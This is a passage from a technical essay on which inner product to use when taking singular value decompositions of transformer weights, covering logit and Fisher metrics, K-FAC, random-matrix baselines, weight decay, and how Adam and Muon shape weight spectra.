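The logit metric and the causal inner product are the same inner product applied to different kinds of vector. The logit metric applies to the vectors a component writes, which are activation directions, and the causal inner product applies to the rows of W_U, which are reading directions. This is why the first is a covariance and the second is an inverse covariance.

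A metric G on activation directions pairs each v with the reading direction r = Gv. For paired vectors to have equal length, the squared length of r must be

vᵀGv = rᵀG⁻¹r

So using G on activation directions amounts to using G⁻¹ on reading directions. The causal inner product applies Cov(w)⁻¹ to reading directions, and on activation directions it therefore becomes Cov(w), which has a simple meaning:

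uᵀCov(w)u = Var(wᵀu)

This is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes that u produces. It differs from the centered logit metric only by a factor of |V|, which doesn't change the singular directions.

The male→female vector came from the rule v = G⁻¹r with G = Cov(w). That step required choosing a metric. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no rule for turning reading directions into activation directions works in every coordinate system, except the rule that sends everything to zero.

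The inverse is easy to put in the wrong place. If Cov(w) = diag(100, 1), a vector along the first axis spreads the logits ten times as much as a vector of equal Euclidean length along the second. Using the paper's Cov(w)⁻¹ as G_out for a writing matrix makes the first vector one tenth as long as the second.

### The Fisher metric

Uniform weighting treats a token the model would never predict here as equal to the most likely one. To measure the change in the prediction itself, let p be the predicted probabilities at some position, and let

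a(x) = log Σ_y exp(w_yᵀx)

so that log p(y) = w_yᵀx − a(x). If we add u to x, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old prediction to the new one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is

KL = a(x + u) − a(x) − uᵀ∇a(x)

The gradient ∇a(x) is the average row of W_U under p, and the matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of the rows under p. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

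KL ≈ ½ uᵀHu,  H = Cov_p(w) = W_Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W_U

H is the Fisher metric of the softmax. The quantity uᵀHu = Var_p(wᵀu) is again the variance of the logit changes, but with each token weighted by its predicted probability. If the model gives all tokens the same probability, H equals Cov(w).

In the three-token example, suppose the model gives the first two tokens probability ½ each and the third probability 0. Then H = diag(0, ¼). Writing along the first axis raises the logits of the first two tokens equally, so it has no effect on the output probabilities. The top output direction of M is now the second axis, which favours the second token over the first.

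H is different at every position, but an SVD needs a single metric, so one has to average H over some text. The result is not the same as weighting tokens by how often they appear. If the model's average prediction matches the token frequencies f, the law of total covariance gives

Cov_f(w) = E[Cov_p(w)] + Cov(E_p[w])

where the outer average and covariance are over positions. The last term measures how much the average predicted row varies from one context to another. A direction that separates French words from English ones can have a large variance under f, since bilingual text contains both. Within any one passage the model usually knows the language, so the averaged Fisher metric gives the direction little length.

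| Weight of each token | Metric on written vectors | Squared length of u |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no centering | W_UᵀW_U | sum of squared logit changes |
| equal | Cov(w) | variance of logit changes across the vocabulary |
| frequency in text | Cov_f(w) | the same, mostly over common tokens |
| predicted probability | E[Cov_p(w)] | about twice the average KL divergence |

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use the Fisher geometry for steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations. A common approach trains a linear probe for a concept and adds the probe's weights to the stream. They call this a type mismatch, since a probe is a direction for reading the stream. For small steps, their method adds H⁻¹β instead of the probe β. They prove that this reaches a given probe score with the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction.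 In one example, they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs to third-person forms on a sentence ending "to build and". Adding the probe directly moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while their method shifted it from "maintain" to "maintains".

Their interpolation experiments show that H varies with context, and an averaged metric doesn't capture this variation. Halfway along a straight line between the final vectors for two contexts, the model favours tokens that suit both and suppresses answers specific to one, such as "Paris" or "Berlin". Halfway between the average predicted rows, it gives an even mixture of the two predictions. If H were the same everywhere, the two paths would coincide.

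### Rescaling the embeddings

Some models rescale their token embeddings, and researchers sometimes do it themselves. Gemma models multiply every embedding e_t, a column of W_E, by √d before the first layer. Including this factor in W_E multiplies all the singular values by √d but does not change the singular directions or their order. The model still computes the same function if the code stops applying the factor and any unembedding that shares the matrix keeps its old values. Using a different factor changes the function, because the embeddings become larger or smaller relative to what the layers add to them. To preserve the function in an RMSNorm model, one would have to scale everything else that writes to the stream in the same proportion.

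Scaling each coordinate separately turns W_E into SW_E, with S diagonal, and generally changes the singular directions. Because of the normalization, the rest of the network can compensate for this scaling only if all the entries of S have the same absolute value. The final gain D_f, however, comes after the last normalization, so folding it into the unembedding doesn't change any logit. The logit metric for a writing matrix is therefore D_f W_UᵀW_U D_f, and code that builds the metric from the stored W_U omits both factors of D_f.

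Weighting tokens by frequency means taking the SVD of W_E Q^(1/2), where Q is the diagonal matrix of token frequencies. The singular directions in the stream are the eigenvectors of

W_E Q W_Eᵀ = Σ_t q_t e_t e_tᵀ

which is the second-moment matrix of the embeddings as they occur in text. The plain SVD of W_E gives a rare token as much influence as "the". The frequency-weighted version is simply the activation-weighted SVD of W_E, because the input to W_E is a vector with a single 1 in the position of the current token, and the second-moment matrix of those inputs is Q.

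These weights should be applied only in the analysis. Multiplying each unembedding row by √q_t in the checkpoint would multiply that token's logit by √q_t and change the model's predictions.

*Zipfian Whitening* (2024) gives some evidence that weighting word vectors by frequency works better than weighting them uniformly. It whitens the vectors using each kind of average and scores the results on sentence-level tasks. Frequency weighting raised the score from 52.21 to 66.92 in one comparison and from 56.03 to 66.50 in another. These tasks test whether the vectors capture the meaning of a sentence, so they are only indirect evidence about which singular directions of an embedding matrix are interpretable. Whitening the rows of W_U would change a transformer's predictions unless we inserted a compensating matrix between the final norm and the unembedding.

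### Middle layers

All the metrics so far measure a vector's direct effect on the logits. This makes sense for a head in the last layer but can fail badly for an early one. For example, an early head may copy information about the previous token into the residual stream, where a later head uses it to determine where to attend. The copied information may have no useful direct effect on the logits, in which case an SVD of W_U M would rank the head's output by incidental effects.

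To include the later layers, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final vector with respect to the stream vector at some earlier layer. A small vector u added at that layer becomes about Ju at the end, so the KL divergence is about

½ uᵀJᵀHJu

The metric JᵀHJ is the "pullback" of H. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that the metric may be degenerate, meaning some nonzero vectors have zero length. J also accounts for the normalizations, so there is no need to hold any divisor fixed.

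One can estimate the pullback without computing J. Sample a token y from the model's own prediction, and let g be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the earlier stream vector. By the chain rule, g = Jᵀ(w_y − E_p[w]), so averaging over y gives

E[ggᵀ] = JᵀCov_p(w)J = JᵀHJ

The second moment of the gradient g is the Fisher metric at that layer. In practice the loss usually sums over all positions, so g also includes the effect on later predictions. Using the true next token instead of a sampled one gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.

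In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the pullback exactly for GPT-2 small and found it far from the dot product. Its eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. They also steered three models towards three changes in verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and measured how much the rest of the prediction changed. For the same change in the verb, replacing the pullback with the dot product increased this side effect by a median factor of 1.30 on GPT-2 small. At early and middle layers, the factor was 1.79 for Llama-3-8B and 2.45 for Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layer tested in each of these two models, the pullback's advantage was no longer significant.

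*FishBack* also reports results for using H at the earlier layers without J. On GPT-2 small, side effects were then 1.35 to 2.72 times as large as with the pullback. At three of the four layers H alone did worse than the dot product, so a metric that is right at the output can be worse than no correction at earlier layers. Oddly, leaving out J did the most harm in the later layers, where there is less network left to account for, and *FishBack* offers no explanation. These experiments tested vectors added to the residual stream, not singular directions of weights, but both depend on correctly measuring the effect of a vector written to the stream.

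### K-FAC and the two-sided metric

An output-side metric computed from gradients can be combined with the activation second-moment matrix C on the input side. If a weight matrix W changes by Δ, its output for an input x changes by Δx, and the log-probability of a sampled token changes by about gᵀΔx, where g is now the gradient at the output of W. The average of (gᵀΔx)² measures how sensitive the predictions are to Δ. Computing it exactly for every possible Δ requires the Fisher matrix of the weights, which has a row and a column for each weight. Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity*, give its size as 2 × 10¹⁵ entries for a single layer of Llama 2 7B.

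K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, avoids this by treating x and g as independent. Then

E[(gᵀΔx)²] ≈ tr(ΓΔCΔᵀ) = ‖Γ^(1/2)ΔC^(1/2)‖²,  Γ = E[ggᵀ]

where the last norm is the Frobenius norm. This is the error that the weighted SVD minimizes with G_in = C⁻¹ and G_out = Γ, so the matrix to decompose is Γ^(1/2)WC^(1/2). Chekalina and colleagues prove that truncating this kind of SVD minimizes the expected rise in the loss to second order, provided the model is at a minimum of the loss and the Fisher matrix really does split into two factors. They warn that it may not. In some layers of a Llama 2 model, the best pair of factors could leave out a noticeable part of the curvature.

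The two-sided metric also removes an ambiguity that the activation metric leaves. Multiplying row j of a gated MLP's W_up by c_j, and adjusting W_down to match, divides the j-th entry of the gradient at W_up's output by c_j. Γ therefore cancels the rescaling, and W_up keeps the same singular values and reading directions. The same argument applies to a value matrix taken on its own, whose plain SVD depends on an arbitrary basis inside the head.

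Decomposing a gradient instead of a weight matrix requires the inverse factors, because a gradient measures changes to W in the way that a reading direction measures the stream. Ye and colleagues, who chose fine-tuning directions from the average gradient, multiplied it by the inverse square roots of the diagonals of Γ and C. Applying Γ^(1/2) and C^(1/2) to the gradient would exaggerate the coordinates they were trying to correct for.

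A closer approximation to the Fisher matrix does not always give a better decomposition. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Approximation*, compressed the image model DeiT-B with three approximations, keeping the amount of compression fixed:

| Approximation | Cosine similarity to the empirical Fisher matrix | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Shampoo² | 0.17 | 77.2% |
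| KFAC-reduce | 0.13 | 67.0% |
| KFAC-expand | 0.12 | 75.9% |

KFAC-expand averages over single tokens, as the formulas above do. KFAC-reduce first sums over all the tokens of an image and so includes correlations between positions. It matched the Fisher matrix slightly better but lost almost nine more points of accuracy. Thoma and colleagues suggest that these correlations partly reflect the fixed layout of images and don't help to choose directions for a matrix that acts on each token separately. They also found that x and g were far from independent. Their method keeps this dependence within each token but drops the correlations between tokens. It beat the strongest SVD baseline by up to 5.8 points on Swin-B, another image model. However, all three similarities in the table are low, so the comparison is between poor approximations, and a much more accurate one could behave differently.

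### Memorization and loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to separate weights that recite memorized text from weights with more general uses. They collected C and Γ for the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens, sampling the labels from the model's predictions. They then found the eigenvectors v_j of C, with eigenvalues μ_j, and the eigenvectors u_i of Γ, with eigenvalues λ_i, and wrote W as

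W = Σ_i Σ_j c_ij u_i v_jᵀ,  c_ij = u_iᵀWv_j

They ranked the pairs by λ_iμ_j, kept the highest-ranked pairs until these accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

This method takes the directions u_i and v_j from the gradients and activations alone, and W only supplies the coefficients c_ij, so it is not a weighted SVD, although it uses the same two matrices. Every u_i can pair with every v_j, so the edited matrix can keep its full rank. The ranking does not depend on the size of c_ij, whereas under K-FAC the estimated increase in loss from deleting a pair is proportional to c_ij²λ_iμ_j. The basis also depends on the coordinates. In a model with input gains, folding replaces the eigenvectors of DCD with those of C, which generally point in unrelated directions, while the weighted SVD of Γ^(1/2)WC^(1/2) gives the same terms with or without folding.

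To test the edit, they gathered passages that OLMo-2 completed word for word from the preceding text. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to remove from examples of memorized text, and with deleting the smallest terms of a plain SVD:

| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotes recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
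| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Plain SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

On the 7B model, the plain SVD did about as well as K-FAC. The two edits changed different layers, which were chosen by search, so the table compares the best version of each method rather than two bases for the same matrices. K-FAC's advantage was clearer on OLMo-2 1B, which still recited 27.7% of the quotes after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

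The K-FAC edit also did better than the SVD edit on an image classifier trained with 10% of the labels replaced at random. Both edits cut the share of random labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model gave the correct label for 66.5% of the randomly labeled images after the K-FAC edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the K-FAC edit and to 67.8% with the SVD edit.

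The loss for a memorized example is very sensitive to certain changes in the weights, but memorization still ranks low on the list. Merullo and colleagues explain that the sensitive directions differ from one example to the next, so each contributes little to an average over millions of tokens, while directions that many inputs share add up. After the low-ranked components were deleted, the model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning but only 66–74% on mathematics. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on factual questions changed little for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives, the rarest relation. The top of a curvature-weighted list therefore leaves out much of what the model uses for arithmetic and rare facts.

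### Large changes and confident predictions

Fisher and gradient metrics describe small changes, but deleting a singular term can cause a large one. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the first a probability of 99%. The variance of a change to one token's logit is proportional to 0.99 × 0.01, about 25 times smaller than if the tokens were equally likely. If an edit lowers the first token's logit by 5, its probability drops to 40%. The KL divergence is 0.86, but the second-order formula gives 0.12, about seven times too small.

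The error is most likely to matter when a head's output makes the model confident. The gradient is small at such positions because the model is already confident, so the averaged metric assigns little length to the directions the head writes. Redundancy has a similar effect, since a small change to one head may not matter if another head supports the same prediction. The uniform logit metric doesn't shrink when the model is confident and needs no text or gradients, but it still leaves out the later layers. One can test a term that ranks low under a gradient metric by deleting it on prompts where the head is active and computing the KL divergence directly.

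## The case for decomposing unprocessed weights

The best argument for taking the plain SVD of raw weights is that training operated on them directly. The raw matrix W started as random numbers, weight decay shrank it, and the optimizer computed each update from the gradient with respect to W. None of these steps used the folded matrix WD. The raw coordinates are therefore a natural place to look for traces of learning, even though the network's function does not determine how scale is split between W and D.

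### Random matrices as a baseline

A matrix of pure noise also has leading singular directions, and they mean nothing. To recognize learned directions, we need to know which singular values noise alone would produce. Suppose the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and the matrix has N entries along its longer side and M along its shorter one. The Marchenko–Pastur law states that, for large matrices, nearly all the singular values lie between

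ν₋ = σ(√N − √M)  and  ν₊ = σ(√N + √M)

with density

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πMσ²ν)

For a matrix with the shape of GPT-2 small's W_in, 3072 × 768, the range is 27.7σ to 83.1σ. For a square matrix, the range starts at zero, so no singular value can fall below it.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared this law with the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated agreement with the law as evidence of randomness and departures from it as evidence of learning. Query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the law's upper edge, while those of attention output matrices mostly stayed within its range. The singular values of Pythia's MLP matrices departed from the law at both ends.

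They then compared each input singular vector with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs and recorded the best match. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the cosine of the best match exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. For a random vector in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.12.

Staats and colleagues got more direct evidence by deleting singular values, a tenth at a time, from every Pythia matrix of a given type. The largest tenth mattered most, but in the MLP matrices the smallest tenth mattered more than tenths from the middle. In BERT, deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions made little difference, but deleting it after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, published at NeurIPS in 2025, reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be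 the third most influential.

Some of the directions with small singular values might rank near the top of an activation-weighted SVD if the inputs vary a lot along them. The overlap scores don't show whether they do, because they record the best match among all the eigenvectors, regardless of variance.

### What folding does to the baseline

Folding multiplies column k of the noise by γ_k, so its entries have variance σ²γ_k² instead of σ², and the standard Marchenko–Pastur law no longer applies.

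Take an N × M noise matrix with more rows than columns, and let every gain be 1 except one, which is g. A standard result on random matrices is that a singular value leaves the bulk if g² is above 1 + √(M/N) or below 1 − √(M/N), and that it lies near

σg√(N + M/(g² − 1))

For the 3072 × 768 matrix, a single gain above 1.22 is enough to push a singular value past the upper edge. A gain of 3 produces a singular value of 169σ, twice the upper edge, with an input direction about 11° from that coordinate's axis. Someone using the plain law would call this a strongly learned feature, although the matrix contains only noise.

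Small gains create false outliers at the lower end of the spectrum. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) examined a layer in a small transformer where one coordinate had become extremely large. The eight largest coordinates had gains between 0.65 and 0.84, against a median of about 1.25 for the rest. If the rest were exactly 1.25, folding these gains into a noise matrix of the same proportions would push eight singular values below the lower edge of the bulk. The lowest would fall 16% below the edge, and its input direction would have a cosine of about 0.9 with its coordinate axis. The one for the gain of 0.84 would barely leave the bulk. Since these coordinates have the largest activations, the input directions would probably overlap with eigenvectors of the activation covariance. A random matrix would then show both outliers among its small singular values and this overlap, the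 combination that Staats and colleagues found in trained matrices.

But comparing weights with noise does not require raw weights, because we can correct the baseline. We can do this by repeatedly filling a matrix with random entries, multiplying it by D, and computing its singular values. We can also calculate the same baseline from a more general form of the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Analyses of raw weights also require corrections. Staats and colleagues estimated σ from each trained matrix because regularization had shrunk some of Llama's weights. *Weight matrices compression based on PDB model in deep neural networks* (Wu, Zhu and Li, 2025) replaces the usual noise model with a more general one that has two bulks. Little of the initial noise may survive training. At its peak, the weight decay in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shrinks each weight by a fraction of 1.81 × 10⁻⁴ per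 step, which halves the remaining contribution of the initial values about every 3,800 steps. Some models initialize their output projections at zero, so those matrices never contained initial noise.

Correcting the baseline removes false outliers, but it can't recover a learned direction that folding has moved into the bulk. Suppose training adds to the 3072 × 768 noise matrix a term of size 60σ that reads from a single coordinate. The raw matrix then has a singular value of about 90σ, above the bulk's edge at 83.1σ. If that coordinate has a gain of ½ and the others have a gain of 1, the folded matrix has no singular value outside the bulk. Learned structure is easiest to separate from noise in coordinates where the noise is uniform, and these are probably closer to the raw coordinates. But the gain also halves the learned term's effect on the network, so ranking the term lower makes sense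 when studying what the network computes.

### Weight decay and the gains

The earlier formula γ_j² = 1 + ‖w_j‖² described training without weight decay. Now let λ be the decay rate of the matrix and μ that of the gains. Under continuous gradient descent,

d/dt (γ_j² − ‖w_j‖²) = 2λ‖w_j‖² − 2μγ_j²

The loss does not appear here because it depends only on the product γ_jw_j, so its gradient changes γ_j² and ‖w_j‖² at the same rate.

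If the gains and columns decay at the same rate, the difference shrinks towards zero, and each gain ends up equal to the length of its column. If the gains are exempt from decay (μ = 0), the difference keeps growing as long as the column is not zero, because decay shrinks the column and the gain grows to compensate. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with noisy gradients, that exempt gains grow without bound while decayed gains stay bounded.

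Exempting the gains from weight decay may affect singular directions less than this suggests. Suppose the loss keeps the folded column γ_jw_j at a fixed length a_j. If the gains and weights decay equally, the length of the stored column w_j tends to √a_j. If the gains are exempt, its length eventually becomes proportional to √a_j, with a factor that shrinks over time but is the same for every column. In this simple model, exemption therefore mainly changes the overall scale of the raw matrix, and the singular directions end up the same.

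The raw weights have a less obvious problem when several matrices share a gain. The ‖w_j‖² in the formula then becomes a sum over all of those matrices. Suppose the folded value matrix has columns of length 1 at two coordinates. The folded query and key columns are zero at the first coordinate, and their squared lengths at the second add up to 15. With equal decay, the gains settle at 1 and 2, so the stored value columns have lengths 1 and ½. The SVD of the raw value matrix therefore depends partly on the query and key weights.

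Decaying both gains and weights also makes the coordinate axes special. For a folded column of length a_j, the smallest possible value of ‖w_j‖² + γ_j² is 2a_j, so the combined penalty amounts to a penalty on the sum of the folded columns' lengths. Statisticians use such penalties to set whole columns to zero, and here the penalty would favour matrices that read from few coordinates of the stream.

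Trained models show the same kind of compensation. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports a run in which weight decay changed the size of the query weights and the gain changed in the opposite direction, so the size of the queries stayed stable. The raw singular values of the query weights would have shown a change that the gain offset.

Models differ in whether weight decay is applied to their normalization gains. Beam was trained without weight decay on its RMSNorm gains. Wang and colleagues trained 0.5-billion-parameter Gemma models and got better results when they decayed the gains that come directly before a matrix. In the small models of *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), accuracy exceeded 87% but stayed near chance when the normalization parameters were exempt from decay. This failure is not general,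 since large models such as Beam train well with exempt gains.

### Adam and the coordinate axes

Adam, for years the standard optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v. It changes each weight by −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. Without the averaging, this change would be −η times the sign of the gradient, so every weight would move by the same amount.

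Such a rule depends on the coordinates. If the gradient is (3, 1), which is 18.4° from the first axis, the update is along (1, 1), at 45°. In coordinates rotated so that the gradient lies along an axis, the update would follow the gradient. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in both systems.

It also matters whether we train W or WD. Multiplying a column of the gradient by a positive gain does not change the signs of its entries, so with the gains held fixed, a sign update to W changes column k of WD in proportion to γ_k. Plain gradient descent on W changes that column in proportion to γ_k² times the gradient with respect to WD.

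Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, traced extreme values in some residual-stream coordinates to this property of Adam. The residual stream should have no privileged basis, but in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20–60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. To detect a privileged basis in general, they measured the kurtosis of the coordinates of each activation vector. Kurtosis measures how common extreme values are, and it should be 3 if features point in random directions. The measured values were far higher, but after a random rotation they were almost exactly 3.

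Elhage and colleagues still found the extreme values after replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that had a single shared gain. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which made rounding error an unlikely explanation. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all the layers shared one rotation, the extreme values appeared in the layers' coordinates but not in the stream's. When each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared. Both models performed about as well as the original. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the extreme values to the Adam optimizer, but allowed that another mechanism might contribute.

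More recent evidence supports the idea that Adam's result depends on the basis. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, initialized two transformers to compute the same function, with the queries and keys of one rotated inside each head. The two models stayed together under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and their final QK products differed by 56% in relative Frobenius norm. The divergence at the first step is the cleaner evidence, since training can amplify even tiny differences.

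*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that GPT-2 trained significantly worse when Adam worked in rotated coordinates. This seems to conflict with the equal performance that Elhage and colleagues saw, but the difference may be due to the scope of the rotation. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream, whereas the GPT-2 experiment mixed parameters from across the whole network. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) likewise found that broader rotations hurt training more.

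Adam is thus a reason to look at raw coordinates, but a poor reason to take an SVD in them. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, show that the sign update is steepest descent when an update's size is the largest absolute value of its entries. No inner product gives this measure, because the updates of size at most 1 form a cube, whereas an inner product would give an ellipsoid. An SVD treats all rotated axes alike, but Adam's updates depend on the stored axes, so individual columns and coordinates are a better place to look for Adam's effects.

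### Muon and the dot product

The argument is stronger for Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon takes a running average G of the gradient, with SVD G = Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ, and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1, so the update is −η Σ u_i v_iᵀ. It approximates this with a short sequence of matrix multiplications instead of computing an SVD.

To see what this update optimizes, consider any change Δ whose largest singular value is at most η. To first order, the loss changes by

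Σ s_i u_iᵀΔv_i

No term u_iᵀΔv_i can be lower than −η, and Muon's update reaches −η in every term. Muon's update is therefore the steepest descent step when we measure an update by its largest singular value, as Bernstein and Newhouse show for Shampoo, a related optimizer, with its averaging turned off. The largest singular value depends on the dot product on both sides of the matrix. If we rotate the input coordinates, the update rotates with them, so Muon has no preferred axes. Rescaling the coordinates by different amounts does change the result.

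For example, suppose the gradient with respect to WD is the identity and D = diag(3, 1). The gradient with respect to W is then diag(3, 1). Muon sets this gradient's singular values to 1 and changes W by −ηI, so WD changes by −η diag(3, 1). If Muon were applied directly to the folded matrix WD, it would change WD by −ηI. So Muon training uses the dot product on raw coordinates, the same inner product as the plain SVD of W.

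Muon uses raw coordinates in practice, but the theory behind it would favour folding whenever the gains are unequal. Bernstein and Newhouse argue that each layer should have a norm that suits its inputs and outputs. Linear layers usually receive and produce vectors whose entries have a root mean square of about 1, so the norm for these layers is the largest singular value multiplied by √(d_in/d_out). Bernstein and Newhouse also derive a bound on the squared loss of a linear model, assuming that every input has length √d_in. The vector x̂ before the gain has this length, but the vector Dx̂ that the raw matrix receives generally does not. If we repeat their derivation for the raw matrix, the bound contains the largest singular value of ΔD instead of Δ.

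For embeddings, where each input selects a single token, Bernstein and Newhouse recommend a norm based on the longest column, which does not come from an inner product either. In their Muon runs, Wang and colleagues still used AdamW (Adam with decoupled weight decay) to train the embeddings, the output layer and the gains. Adam's bias toward the coordinate basis can therefore enter a Muon-trained model through these parameters.

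Muon visibly changes the spectra of language models' weight matrices. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that the singular values of the MLP input matrices in a 160-million-parameter model became more even during training with Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that query, key and value matrices had a higher stable rank under Muon than under Adam throughout training. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), Muon also gave higher effective ranks than most other optimizers at the same weight decay.

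The pattern may not extend to every kind of model. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), stable rank collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon in a small language model. In an image model of matched size, stable rank did not collapse under AdamW, and AdamW performed better.

Folding and noise both mix neighbouring singular directions most when their singular values are close, so the choice of inner product matters more when the singular values are more even. All else being equal, the individual singular directions of a Muon-trained matrix should be more sensitive to folding and noise than those of an Adam-trained one, because its singular values are more even. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports that, late in training, the distribution of singular values changes about ten times less under Muon than under Adam, but the singular directions can change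 even when the distribution doesn't.

### From how a matrix was trained to what it computes

Raw weights are a good choice for studying how the optimizer or weight decay shaped a matrix. For this purpose, the difference between two checkpoints is often more informative than the final matrix, because it removes what was already in the matrix at the earlier checkpoint. Each Pythia model comes with about 150 intermediate checkpoints, so one can take the SVD of W_late − W_early directly. Subtracting folded matrices would mix changes in the weights with changes in the layer-norm gains.

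This only works if nobody has rescaled the weights since training. If a compression tool has moved scale from a gain into the next matrix, the raw singular directions no longer reflect the training process alone, though the file may still look like an ordinary checkpoint.

Questions about what the trained network computes are different, because two networks with different training histories can have the same folded weights and compute the same function. The plain SVD of W could still suit these questions if, for example, the inputs are spread evenly after the gain. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that the largest coordinates had the smallest gains, which is some evidence that gains make the spread more even. But a gain about half the typical size would only partly offset a coordinate many times larger than the rest, so one would have to measure the second-moment matrix after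 the gain to know whether the spread is even.
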